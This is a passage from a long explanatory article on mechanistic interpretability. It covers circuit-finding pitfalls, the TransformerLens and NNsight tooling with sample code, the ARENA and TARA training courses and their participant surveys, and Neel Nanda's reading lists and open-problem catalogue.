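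The benchmark makes comparisons fairer, but someone still had to decide what to compare. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that "no choice" of metric is perfect, and that the metric and the corrupted prompt help define the task. If the corruption replaces a name with a random one, the model has to rank "Mary" above that random name, which is different from simply producing "Mary". They also note that the model should be able to do the task. GPT-2 small got 92% of the name sentences right, but 6% of the multiple-choice questions and none of the additions, so a circuit for addition in that model would mean very little.

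Sanity checks test whether a method would produce a result even when there was nothing to find. Examples include repeating an analysis with random weights and testing on unseen prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a dead fish seemed to show brain activity, because the analysis tested thousands of locations without correcting for chance. Its references include the subspace paper and work on whether mechanistic explanations are unique and how much circuit-finding results vary.

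Patching sweeps carry a similar risk. If the effects of 144 heads were pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution, about seven would be at least two standard deviations from the average. Zhang and Nanda knew that nearly all of their detections made sense because they could compare them with a published circuit, which someone studying a new behaviour wouldn't have.

### Choosing problems and doubting results

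Most of this know-how can be written down as rules, such as patching in both directions and swapping names instead of adding noise. Rules for choosing a problem are harder to write. The sentence about Mary and John works well because the answer is a single token, there is one obvious wrong answer, the corrupted version is just as natural, and even a small model usually gets it right. The question of why a model gives bad advice may have none of these advantages. Mueller and colleagues included two little-studied tasks partly because improving methods on the same few examples may not improve them on other tasks.

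In *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, Nanda describes a similar trade-off for beginners. Training a small network on an artificial problem is most likely to produce a satisfying explanation, because the researcher knows what the network is supposed to compute. But he warns that it is easy to find something striking in these toy models that has no relevance to real ones, and that doing such a project in a principled way takes much more skill. He doesn't give a test for which findings are relevant to real models, and there may not be one.

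Knowing when to distrust a result also takes background knowledge. Makelov and colleagues became suspicious of their MLP direction partly because earlier research had found that the layer contributed little. They also considered whether the layer might contain two useful directions whose effects normally cancel out. They thought strong features were unlikely to cancel almost exactly in so many layers, but they could not rule this out for any particular layer, and they acknowledged that a "true" mechanistic explanation is hard to define. A newcomer can copy every step of their experiment without knowing enough to find the result surprising, which is one reason beginners look for a supervisor.

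## What did TransformerLens make easier, and what did it leave hard?

Patching and ablation require software that can read and change a model's activations while the model runs. PyTorch, the library most researchers use to run neural networks, doesn't make this convenient. Calling a language model on some text normally returns the logits and discards nearly all the intermediate activations.

The discarded values are also awkward to locate, because each family of models names its parts differently. On Hugging Face, GPT-2's layers are at `transformer.h`, while those of Meta's Llama models are at `model.layers`. Some values have no name of their own. GPT-2 computes the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads in one multiplication, which gives 2,304 numbers at each token position. Head 5's key is entries 1,088 to 1,151, counting from zero, and someone who takes the wrong 64 entries gets no error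 message. Some fast attention routines never store the attention pattern.

The usual solution is a hook, a function that a researcher attaches to part of a model. PyTorch runs the function whenever that part runs, and the function can record or replace a value. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". The hook sets three neurons in one layer to 10 at the last token, and the model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

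That hook takes six lines of code. But PyTorch attaches hooks to whole modules, such as an attention layer, and a hook can access only the module's inputs and outputs. An attention pattern is computed inside the layer, so an ordinary hook often can't reach it.

### An open version of an internal tool

Anthropic's researchers could inspect and change large models with Garcon, an internal system that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built. When Neel Nanda left the company's interpretability team to work independently, he found plenty of open-source software for training and using models, but very little for studying their internals. In 2022 he wrote his own library, modelled on Garcon. He first called it EasyTransformer and later renamed it TransformerLens. Kevin Wang and colleagues used the early version to study how GPT-2 predicts whether "Mary" or "John" comes next in a sentence.

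Nanda wanted the gap between having an idea and seeing a result to be as short as possible. He also wanted people without a company's infrastructure to be able to enter the field, and argued that a small model in a free online notebook was enough for many important problems.

Nanda no longer maintains the library. Joseph Bloom took over first, followed by Bryce Meyer, and Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026. Paying for this work has been a problem. Meyer applied on the funding site Manifund for $10,000 to cover two months of his time on a redesign. Nanda, who had suggested that he apply, funded those two months and declared his interest as the library's creator.

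Nobody seems to have a reliable count of TransformerLens users. A supporter of Meyer's request wrote that over 500 public code repositories depended on the library. The third-party page depscope's *transformer-lens* lists 19,350 weekly downloads for a 2026 version, but the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls such counts "highly inaccurate". Callum McDougall, who wrote the best-known exercises for the library, called it invaluable in creating his course.

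### Reading and changing activations

The original design has one standard model class, HookedTransformer. Nanda reimplemented the transformer once, with separate query, key and value matrices for each head, and the library converts the weights of GPT-2 and other models to this format. Users can often run code written for one model on another by changing only the model's name.

Every activation has a named hook point. For example, `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` is the attention pattern of all heads in the first layer. Hook points belong to activations instead of modules, so a researcher can intervene in the middle of an attention layer without knowing how its code is organised.

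Two functions do most of the work. The first, `run_with_cache`, runs the model and saves its activations under their names:

```
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
pattern = cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"]
```

The second, `run_with_hooks`, runs the model while the user's functions change chosen activations. The TransformerLens demo notebook uses it to set the value vectors of one first-layer attention head to zero. On one sentence, this raises the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token, from 4.00 to 5.45. The notebook's text refers to head 7 but its code changes head 8, so anyone who copies the code and trusts the text will report the wrong head.

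Patching uses both functions, the first to save the clean run's activations and the second to insert them into the corrupted run. A loop over layers and positions takes only a few lines, but the user still has to choose the prompts, the activation and the metric.

### Finding induction heads in GPT-2

One of the notebook's examples looks for induction heads in GPT-2 small. It generates ten sequences of 50 random tokens and repeats each one, so every input has 100 tokens. The model predicts the first half very badly, because the tokens are random, and the second half very well.

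In the sequence 7, 3, 9, 7, 3, 9, an induction head at the second 7 should attend to the first 3, two places back. When the repeated block is 50 tokens long, the head should attend 49 places back. A head's induction score is the average attention weight it gives to that position over the second half of the input.

The notebook computes the scores with a hook. A cache gives much the same result:

```
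tokens = torch.randint(1000, 10000, (10, 50))
repeated = torch.cat([tokens, tokens], dim=1)
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(repeated)

current = torch.arange(50, 100)
for layer in range(12):
    pattern = cache[f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_pattern"]
    scores = pattern[:, :, current, current - 49].mean(dim=(0, 2))
    print(layer, scores)
```

Each line of output gives the scores for one layer's 12 heads. A head that always attended to the right token would score 1, and one that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.014. Head 5 in layer 5 (the sixth head in the sixth layer, since numbering starts from zero) has an extremely high score. The notebook then loads DistilGPT-2, a smaller model, by name and repeats the test with the same code.

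The notebook's version also averages in one extra position, the last token of the first half, where there is nothing to repeat yet. This changes a score by at most 0.02, too little to affect the conclusion. A similar mistake in a longer calculation could affect the result without triggering a warning.

A high score shows only that a head attends to the right token. The definition that Olsson's group adopted also requires the head to copy that token by raising its logit, according to notes from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University. To test for this, one could look for signs of copying in the head's output-value matrix, or ablate the head and see whether predictions get worse in the second half, though other heads may compensate.

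The test can also miss heads that copy whole words or their meanings, because random tokens don't form meaningful words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes these heads from ones that copy one token at a time. Also, according to a tutorial from Penzai, a library for the JAX framework, the Gemma model tends to get confused when every token in its vocabulary is equally likely, because the result looks nothing like natural text. A low score in a model like this may be caused by the random input rather than the head.

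### Reimplemented models and altered weights

TransformerLens used one shared implementation for every model, which made the library easy to use but hard to maintain. For each new architecture, someone had to write code that reproduced the original model's behaviour, and any difference was a possible bug. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding new models the biggest difficulty in earlier versions and says model support lagged behind the field. The shared code also became hard to read because it needed many switches to handle differences between model families. Nanda recommends that learners read a separate, simpler implementation of GPT-2 instead.

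Some differences from the original models were errors. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.9.0 made several models behave more like the originals and fixed strange output from the Bloom family. Other differences come from rounding. Mixtral, for example, sends each token through only a few of its MLP blocks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts it selects and cause a much larger difference in the output. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in tests at reduced numerical precision, the absolute error in Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002.

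HookedTransformer also changes the model's weights. Before each layer reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the residual stream vector, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. By default, the library merges the scale and offset into the next layer's weights, a step called folding. Suppose the normalised vector is (1, −1), the learned scale is (2, 1), and the next layer has weights (3, 4). Ignoring the offset, scaling gives (2, −1), and the layer computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. Folding changes the weights to (6, 4), which can be applied directly to (1, −1) and give the same result, 6 − 4 = 2.

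The library also centres the weights that write to the residual stream, so that each vector there has a mean of zero. For example, (5, 3, 1) becomes (2, 0, −2). This doesn't affect the next layer, because layer normalisation would have subtracted the mean anyway. The library centres the logits as well, which leaves probabilities and logit differences unchanged.

These changes simplify analysis, but individual weights, residual stream values and raw logits no longer match the original model. A probe trained on the original activations may therefore be inaccurate on the processed ones. The notebook's claim that this processing simplifies the model "without changing the weights" is misleading, because the processing changes the weights and preserves only what they compute.

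Folding can also expose useful information by turning the offset in GPT-2's final layer normalisation into a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. Common tokens such as "the" get a large bonus. "John" gets 2.90 and "Mary" gets 1.60, so "John" starts 1.30 ahead regardless of the sentence. According to the notebook, this difference is about a third of the effect of the circuit that selects between the names.

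Its patching example shows an asymmetry consistent with this bias. The logit difference in favour of "John" is 4.28 when "John" is correct and −2.74 when "Mary" is. The bias is the same in every run, so it cancels out of a recovery score, but it remains when someone tries to divide a single sentence's logit difference among the model's heads.

Other defaults are easy to overlook:

- **An extra token.** The library normally adds a start-of-text token to a string, so a nine-word sentence can have ten tokens, and every position shifts by one. It doesn't add one to token numbers that the user supplies directly, as in the induction test.
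- **Layer numbers.** The notebook patches the residual stream at the start of each layer. It attributes a change that first appears in layers 8 and 9 to heads in layers 7 and 8.
- **Leftover hooks.** `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks when it finishes, but an error can stop it first, and the hooks then affect later runs. Hooks added by hand also remain, which is why *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* tells readers always to call `reset_hooks` afterwards.

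Saving every activation takes a lot of memory. On a text of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2 small computes 12 attention patterns in each of its 12 layers, and each pattern has about a million entries. At four bytes per number, the patterns alone take about 600 megabytes, and the cache also stores the attention scores they are computed from, which take the same amount. To use less memory, users can choose which activations to save and stop the run early, but they have to know in advance what they need.

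### Keeping the original model

NNsight avoids reimplementation by wrapping the original PyTorch model. The researcher writes the experiment inside a marked block of code, and NNsight runs it together with the model when the block ends. Setting the three neurons in the "truth" example takes three lines. The delayed execution can confuse beginners, because values computed inside the block disappear unless the code saves them.

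Separating the experiment from the model also lets the two run on different machines. NNsight can send an experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They think engineering and computing costs are part of the reason. In their tests, remote execution was faster for models with three billion parameters or more. But NDIF can't run closed models such as Claude, and users need the provider's permission for some others.

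They also compared NNsight with TransformerLens on one machine. TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converts the weights. They call this the only exception to otherwise comparable times, but in their results TransformerLens also took nearly three times as long to patch GPT-2 XL. Patching times were almost equal on the two larger models. They conclude that researchers should choose between the libraries mainly on usability and features.

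NNsight keeps each model's internal names and is exposed to changes in Hugging Face's code. For example, Dumas (2025) explains in *nnterp* that Llama and Qwen layers used to return a tuple whose first item held the activations, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to get them. After an update, the layers returned the activations directly. The same code still ran, but `output[0]` now selected only the first text in the batch. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many experiments.

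His library, nnterp, adds standard names on top of NNsight and tests each model as it loads. The tests check, for instance, that activations have the expected shape, attention weights add up to 1, and an intervention changes the output. Dumas calls them sanity checks rather than a guarantee. Access to attention patterns requires a slower version of the model's attention code and can break after a Hugging Face update. Built-in access to queries, keys and values is planned but not yet available.

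TransformerLens has since adopted a similar approach. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, introduced TransformerBridge, which runs the Hugging Face model and uses an adapter to attach standard hook points. For GPT-2, it splits the 2,304 fused numbers into separate queries, keys and values for each head.

| Tool | Model code | Names across models | Queries, keys and values | Weights by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
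| HookedTransformer | Reimplemented | Standard | Separate for each head | Folded and centred |
| NNsight | Original | Each model's own | User extracts them | Original |
| nnterp | Original | Standard | No built-in access yet | Original |
| TransformerBridge | Original | Standard | Separate for each head | Original |

The redesign greatly increased the number of supported models. Meyer put the total for version 2 at about 200, while the project's current page lists more than 9,000 in over 50 architecture families. The project publishes a separate record of which models it has verified from end to end, so a listed model may not have been checked. Larson describes the first adapters for Mamba models, which don't use attention, as rough proofs of concept.

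The change also creates work for learners. Someone who moves an older tutorial to the bridge will get different activations unless they call `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which applies the old folding and centring. The function for loading models has changed, but `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` work as before. Unlike HookedTransformer, the bridge doesn't yet have its own options for spreading a model across several devices.

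Old activation names still work in TransformerLens, but the documentation lists one of the new names for two different quantities. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* uses `attn.hook_out` both for an attention layer's output and for the residual stream after the layer adds that output. The two have the same shape, so confusing them would raise no error. A user can check which one they have by subtracting the residual stream from before the attention layer and seeing whether the layer's output is left.

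Learners can't rely on the older class, HookedTransformer, indefinitely, because the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version. They have also switched off its main acceptance tests because of a technical problem, and TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns that changes to the class's internals now need extra manual checking.

### Tools for features and attribution graphs

TransformerLens mainly gives access to a model's own components. Researchers who want to study learned features use other tools. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer explains that he removed a recently added class for sparse autoencoders and refers its users to SAELens, Joseph Bloom's library for training and analysing them. Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up individual features and see the texts that activate them, without writing code.

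Neuronpedia also displays attribution graphs for selected models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) names circuit-tracer as the open-source reference implementation of Anthropic's method for making them. Circuit-tracer replaces each MLP layer with a transcoder, a small network trained to imitate the layer using features, most of which are inactive on any given text. It adds back the transcoder's errors on the chosen prompt, holds the attention patterns fixed, and calculates how strongly each feature directly affects later features and the output.

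A user can therefore get a graph without building any of this, but its error terms represent computation that the features don't explain. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why each head attended where it did. Memory limits the graph's size too, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced only the 7,500 most influential features. People still have to group and name the features, work that *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* tries to reduce.

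New tools continue to appear. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for cross-layer transcoders, which can write to several later layers, and for the graphs made from them. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a version of circuit tracing that includes attention. They also wrote that building an interpretability tool with an AI model now often costs only a few dollars, but that the resulting tools are hard to find and poorly organised. Neuronpedia has therefore started a public directory of tools, papers and replications, which its editors are still filling in.

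## How do exercise courses teach the subject, and what do their results show?

A library like TransformerLens shortens the code for an experiment, but beginners still need practice in running experiments and noticing when one has gone wrong. Exercises with known answers give them some of that practice without a supervisor. The best-known set in mechanistic interpretability is Callum McDougall's, which is part of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. ARENA runs a five-week course in London and publishes its material free online. It borrowed much of its approach from a 2022 bootcamp run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California.

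### From MLAB to ARENA

Anthropic's researchers published the Transformer Circuits exercises to go with the 2021 framework paper. Readers write down the individual weights of an attention head so that it carries out a given algorithm, such as copying. The researchers had found that this helped expose gaps in their own understanding. However, a reader working alone has to judge whether their answer is right.

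Redwood Research's Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) gave learners more feedback. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* advertised about 20 places on a three-week course in January 2022, and 28 people took part. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy.

Buck and Nadeau (2022) report in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* that participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs. They wrote well-known networks from scratch, including an image classifier and the language models BERT and GPT-2, and loaded the original model's trained weights into some of them. This step is a demanding check of the code, because omitting a scaling step or swapping two dimensions will usually produce output that doesn't match the original. Buck and Nadeau preferred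 small tasks like these to replicating whole papers because learners find out much sooner whether they have understood something.

Redwood Research ran MLAB twice and has no plans to run it again. The material wasn't public, though people can request the curriculum.

ARENA made this style of teaching available to people who couldn't attend a bootcamp. In their report on its second run in 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall say they combined MLAB's curriculum with one by the researcher Jacob Hilton. They based much of the interpretability chapter on Neel Nanda's open-source material. Participants gave that chapter a median of 9 out of 10 for being well structured, compared with 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for training large models. O'Rourke and McDougall think much of the gap arose because fewer people had tried the later chapters beforehand, which suggests that good exercises depend partly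 on testing by earlier learners.

### The interpretability chapter

By 2026 the chapter had twelve sets of exercises, which Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, a blog post from a Japanese IT company, lists in full. The main ones are:

| Exercises | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| Transformers from scratch | Build GPT-2, then train a transformer and generate text |
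| Introduction to mechanistic interpretability | Use TransformerLens to find induction heads |
| Indirect object identification | Repeat the study of how GPT-2 chooses between "Mary" and "John" |
| Superposition | Study toy models that store more features than they have dimensions |
| Sparse autoencoders | Examine learned features and the circuits they form |
| Linear probes | Train small classifiers on a model's activations |
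| Activation oracles | Question a language model trained to describe activations in words |
| Attribution graphs | Trace how features affect one another on a single prompt |

ARENA added the last three in early 2026 as part of a larger expansion. The remaining sets cover narrower cases, such as a model that checks whether brackets balance and one that plays the board game Othello.

The exercise on induction heads illustrates the method. The notebook gives learners an attention-only model with two layers of 12 heads, much like those in the 2021 framework paper. They run it on repeated random tokens and write code to identify which of the 24 heads are induction heads. The notebook also supplies plotting tools, a description of what each function should return, and automatic tests for some of the functions. Learners can open hints or a worked solution.

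Learners can easily look one place too far back here, at the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it. They get plausible scores and no error message, and may even find a head with a high score, since some heads do attend to that earlier copy. This mistake could go unnoticed for weeks in a research project, but in the exercise learners can find it within minutes by comparing their heads with the solution.

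The support that exercise courses provide also removes most of the decisions a researcher would have to make. In the exercises on "Mary" and "John", learners already know which behaviour to study, which sentences to pair and which metric to use, so they practise patching but get much less practice in choosing a corrupted prompt or judging whether a surprising result is real.

Puzzles leave more to the learner because they don't divide the investigation into steps. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, inspired by a similar series from McDougall, provides a small trained network each month. The learner knows what the network does, such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and has to work out what algorithm it uses. However, someone else has still chosen the problem, and it probably has a neat answer.

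### What ARENA participants reported

Participants in ARENA's London course spend one week on transformers and interpretability. They attend a morning lecture and work mostly in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. ARENA surveys them before the first day and on the last day, asking them to rate their skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert).

| Cohort | Participants | Interpretability skill | Identifying circuits | Estimated self-study time |
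|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 4.0 → 8.0 | 3.1 weeks |
| 6.0, September–October 2025 | 27 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 7.9 | 3.5 weeks |
| 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 3.2 weeks |
| 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 4.3 → 7.9 | 2.4 weeks |

The last column gives participants' average estimate of how long they would have needed to learn the week's material equally well on their own. ARENA gives the final skill rating for 8.0 as 6.4 in its summary and 6.3 later, a difference too small to matter.

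Self-rated skill rose by at least 2.4 points in every cohort, so participants felt they had learned a lot. The differences between cohorts are harder to interpret. The final ratings in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 differ by 0.6 points. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference between groups of this size would be about 0.54, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

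Confidence in identifying circuits rose more than general skill did. One reason may be that the course covers a few specific techniques, while mechanistic interpretability is a whole field that looks larger as people learn more about it. Similarly, some ARENA 6.0 participants said their ratings understated their progress because they hadn't known enough at the start to see what they lacked.

The next two cohorts therefore looked back at their first survey and judged how accurate it had been. In ARENA 7.0, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves, or been accurate. In ARENA 8.0, most thought their ratings had been about right, two thought they had been too high, and a significant minority thought they had been too low. For that minority, the recorded improvement is probably too large. This check is useful, but it also relies on self-assessment.

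Several participants in ARENA 8.0 found the interpretability week more intense than the rest of the course, and some said that they and others got only about halfway through the material. The interpretability chapter had eight days in 2023 and now has five, although ARENA has added a good deal of material since then. Interpretability was still the most popular part of the course, with 9 of the 26 participants choosing it as their favourite.

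### Why did the self-study estimate fall?

The estimate for the interpretability week was 3.1 weeks in ARENA 5.0, rose to 3.5 in 6.0, then fell to 3.2 and later to 2.4. ARENA notes the latest drop but doesn't establish a cause.

Between 7.0 and 8.0, the estimate for reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 weeks to 3.3 and the estimate for neural network fundamentals rose from 1.6 to 2.6, while the total for the whole course hardly changed, from 9.4 weeks to 9.6. AI coding assistants could explain the drop, since they can explain code and find bugs for someone working alone, but if they had made self-study easier in general, the estimates for other subjects should have fallen too.

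Participants in 8.0 may also have covered less. The question was about reaching the same level of proficiency, and someone who finished half the exercises has less to reproduce. The cohorts also differed, with more doctoral students and fewer software engineers in 8.0. None of these explanations has been tested, and the estimates are guesses about something participants didn't do.

Even an accurate estimate would not show whether participants would have finished the material without the course. One ARENA 8.0 participant said the main benefit was that the program "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than that it taught the material much faster.

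### What the ratings can't show

ARENA has no control group, and some of the motivated people who apply would have studied the subject anyway. Nine people selected for 7.0 and eight selected for 8.0 couldn't attend, and they might serve as a rough comparison group. If they answered the same surveys on the same dates as the participants, ARENA could see how much similar people improve without the course. The comparison would be imperfect, because whatever kept them away may also have kept them from studying.

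Participants are also far from typical beginners. ARENA selects them with a coding test and interviews, and describes the course as not truly entry-level. In ARENA 8.0, 12 of the 26 participants had or were pursuing a doctorate, and 8 came from AI safety work or fellowships. Before the course, they rated their ability to build a simple one-layer transformer at 6.6 out of 10 on average. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a less experienced programmer would do.

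A more basic limitation is that the ratings measure confidence rather than skill. Participants gave their final ratings on the last day, to the organisation that had taught and housed them for weeks, and may have felt generous. They also had not yet tried to use the techniques in a new job or project. Someone who has repeated a published study can be confident about identifying circuits and still be unable to tell a circuit from an artefact in an unfamiliar model.

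In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted to measure learning by something other than self-report. They proposed judging each final project on criteria such as depth of understanding, originality and whether others could replicate it. Three years later, ARENA's main evidence for learning still comes from surveys.

O'Rourke and McDougall picked out the final projects that impressed them most, so these show what some participants can do but not what a typical participant achieved. One group in 2023 studied how a network trained to solve mazes came to pursue the wrong goal, and another traced how information moves through a language model. Several people continued their projects long after the course ended.

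Jobs are even weaker evidence of learning. At the end of ARENA 8.0, six participants had full-time positions in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course started. To test whether the course made participants better researchers, ARENA would need to follow them for a year or more and compare their work with that of similar people who hadn't attended.

A short practical test would need far fewer resources. Participants could try to explain an unfamiliar toy model before the course and a different one of similar difficulty afterwards, and independent researchers could grade the explanations without knowing which were written before the course. The test would show whether participants could use the techniques without step-by-step instructions, though it wouldn't fully measure research ability.

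### A part-time course in Australia

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) offered ARENA material to the many people who can't spend five weeks in London. It taught the material in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays from March to May 2025. Participants met from 9:30 to 5:00, worked in pairs and had help from a remote teaching assistant. They also studied for an average of nearly three and a half hours each week between sessions. Transformers and interpretability took up five of the 14 weeks.

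Of the 21 people who started, 19 completed the course, a high rate for a part-time programme. To complete it, participants had to attend at least ten sessions and present a project, but they didn't have to finish every exercise. The organisers left out reinforcement learning because the full ARENA curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at one ARENA day per Saturday.

Participants paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they completed the course. Regular meetings and a partner probably helped as well, although partners rotated and some participants said differences in skill held them back. One small cohort is not enough to separate the effects of the bond, the meetings and the selection of participants.

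Each week, the organisers asked participants how confidently they could explain the main ideas to someone new. These weekly ratings are more specific than a single rating for the whole field, and they identified the exercises on the Othello-playing model as the hardest. However, participants rated themselves, and nobody tested whether they could explain the ideas.

At the end of TARA, participants estimated their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone. The average was 41.8%, and nine of the 19 put it at 30% or lower. These estimates are more informative about independent study than ARENA's estimates in weeks, because they account for the possibility of giving up. But they come only from people who completed TARA, who may have underestimated what they could have done without it.

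TARA cost about 900 Australian dollars per participant, partly because volunteers did much of the work and the venues were free. Other groups have also reused ARENA's material. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, for example, describes a two-week course in 2025 that included some of it.

### Learning by doing research at university

David Bau's course at Northeastern University is closer to a supervised research project. As Bau Lab's *Week 0* explains, interdisciplinary teams of about three students study how language models represent concepts from outside computer science. They spend two weeks on foundations and seven on methods such as steering, circuits, probes and sparse autoencoders, then cover more advanced topics, including scepticism about results. They aim to write a paper suitable for submission to NeurIPS or a similar conference.

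Students therefore have to choose a question and defend their answer, which ARENA participants do mostly in their final projects. Outsiders can also judge a paper, unlike a confidence rating. But students depend on teachers and teammates for feedback that an automatic test could give immediately. A team can also produce a good paper even if one member has learned little.

An earlier version of the course put more emphasis on discussing papers. In notes for a 2024 class, Loftus and colleagues point out that a model's vectors have fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so the tokens can't all have perpendicular vectors. They ask the class whether this matters. Automatic tests can't mark the answer, but questions like this help students decide when a mathematical fact has practical consequences.

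The current course also treats the older literature as optional. Bau Lab lists the 2021 framework paper as supplementary reading and calls it "Dense but foundational". Students can use the methods first and learn the notation when they need it.

### People who use the free exercises alone

Most of the people who could benefit from ARENA's exercises will never attend a course. By 2023 the site had received more than 2,800 unique visitors and over 300 people had joined its Slack group, so the material reached well beyond the classroom. These figures don't include how many people finished a chapter, and no completion rate for independent learners seems to exist.

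Individual accounts suggest that people can learn from the material without a teacher. In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, ziyuewang25 describes spending around eight hours on the interpretability exercise in Hilton's curriculum, mostly on ARENA's material, and found ARENA's explanations and helper functions very useful. People who give up rarely write about it, so such accounts probably overrepresent successful learners.

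Independent learners have to find their own substitutes for deadlines and teaching assistants. *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, from arena-in-12-weeks, is part of an unofficial guide that spreads the ARENA curriculum over 12 weeks and defines new terms at the start of each lesson. ARENA acknowledged in its report on 6.0 that it had concentrated on the London course and done little for outside learners beyond making the material available. It has since moved everything to a single learning site, where it plans to add user accounts and progress trackers. These could show how far independent learners get and which exercises they stop at.

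## Did reading guides and lists of open problems help newcomers start research?

Course exercises come with a question and a known answer. Someone who has finished them still has to work out what to read next and what to try. Around the end of 2022, Neel Nanda published an annotated reading list, a getting-started guide and a long list of research problems to help with both.

### What to read and what to skip

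The reading list sorts papers into four levels of priority. For many of them, Nanda says which parts deserve close study and which a reader can skim or skip:

| Paper | Study closely | Skim or skip |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 framework paper | Residual stream, paths, QK and OV matrices, induction heads | Tensor products and eigenvalues |
| Olsson and colleagues on induction heads | Main concepts and two of the arguments | Most of the supporting evidence |
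| *Toy Models of Superposition* | When and why superposition occurs | Geometry and learning dynamics |
| Meng and colleagues on facts in GPT-2 | Causal tracing | Editing the model |

The first row would have saved many newcomers a lot of trouble. Nanda co-wrote the framework paper, but he thought its material on tensor products and eigenvalues gave readers the least insight for the effort.

A reader who skips most of the evidence about induction heads could easily miss that it is weaker for large models. The advice to study causal tracing has also become dated. Causal tracing adds noise, and a year after that advice, Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping words in the prompt instead.

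Nanda replaced the list in 2024 with *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, which has the same kind of annotations. He had described his own work on modular addition as perhaps the only truly rigorous reverse engineering in the field. A reader objected and named three other papers, so Nanda softened the claim and linked to the comment.

### When to stop preparing

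The getting-started guide instead addresses beginners' tendency to overestimate how much they need to learn before they try anything. It gives a success criterion for each of several steps. For general machine learning, the learner should be able to write and train a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For software, they should work through Callum McDougall's TransformerLens tutorial and understand 80% of the solutions. For vocabulary, they should have a rough idea of what 80% of the sections in Nanda's glossary are about.

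Nanda deliberately set the machine learning criterion low. It is also the easiest to check, because learners can test whether the network recognises digits but have to judge for themselves whether they understand 80% of a tutorial.

He advised spending at least a third of the time writing code. After learning the basics, newcomers could replicate and extend a paper, work on an open problem or read more widely. He suggested replicating and extending a paper as the default because a list of open problems can overwhelm someone who doesn't yet know why the problems matter.

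### The 200 problems

*200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a series of posts, each covering one area. A post explains why the area matters, gives practical tips and resources, and then lists problems. Nanda marked the ones he found most exciting and graded them by difficulty:

- **A:** suitable for beginners, taking a few days to two weeks after some preparation.
- **B:** approachable for beginners, but likely to take at least several weeks.
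- **C:** harder or less well defined, perhaps a two- to three-month internship project.
- **D:** ambitious, with only a rough idea of how to proceed.

He called these very rough guesses. Jay Bailey, a reader who wanted to sort the problems by difficulty, put them in a shared spreadsheet and announced it in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*. People could also use it to find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. A later version, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has 339 entries, well over the 200 in the title:

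| Area | Entries | Rated A | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | Explain one neuron in a one-layer model |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 | Find how a model forms three-letter acronyms |
| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | 9 | Explain how a small model sorts a list |
| Superposition | 45 | 6 | Change the activation function in a toy model |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | See whether an ability appears suddenly |
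| Techniques and tools | 59 | 10 | Find a case where ablation misleads |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | Test activation patching on an image classifier |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | Explain an agent that learned the wrong goal |
| Features of neurons | 63 | 25 | Find neurons that separate two meanings of "bat" |

Sixty-four entries, fewer than one in five, are rated A, and 25 of those are about the features that neurons represent. A beginner interested in image models or reinforcement learning had no A-rated problem to work on.

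### What makes a problem manageable?

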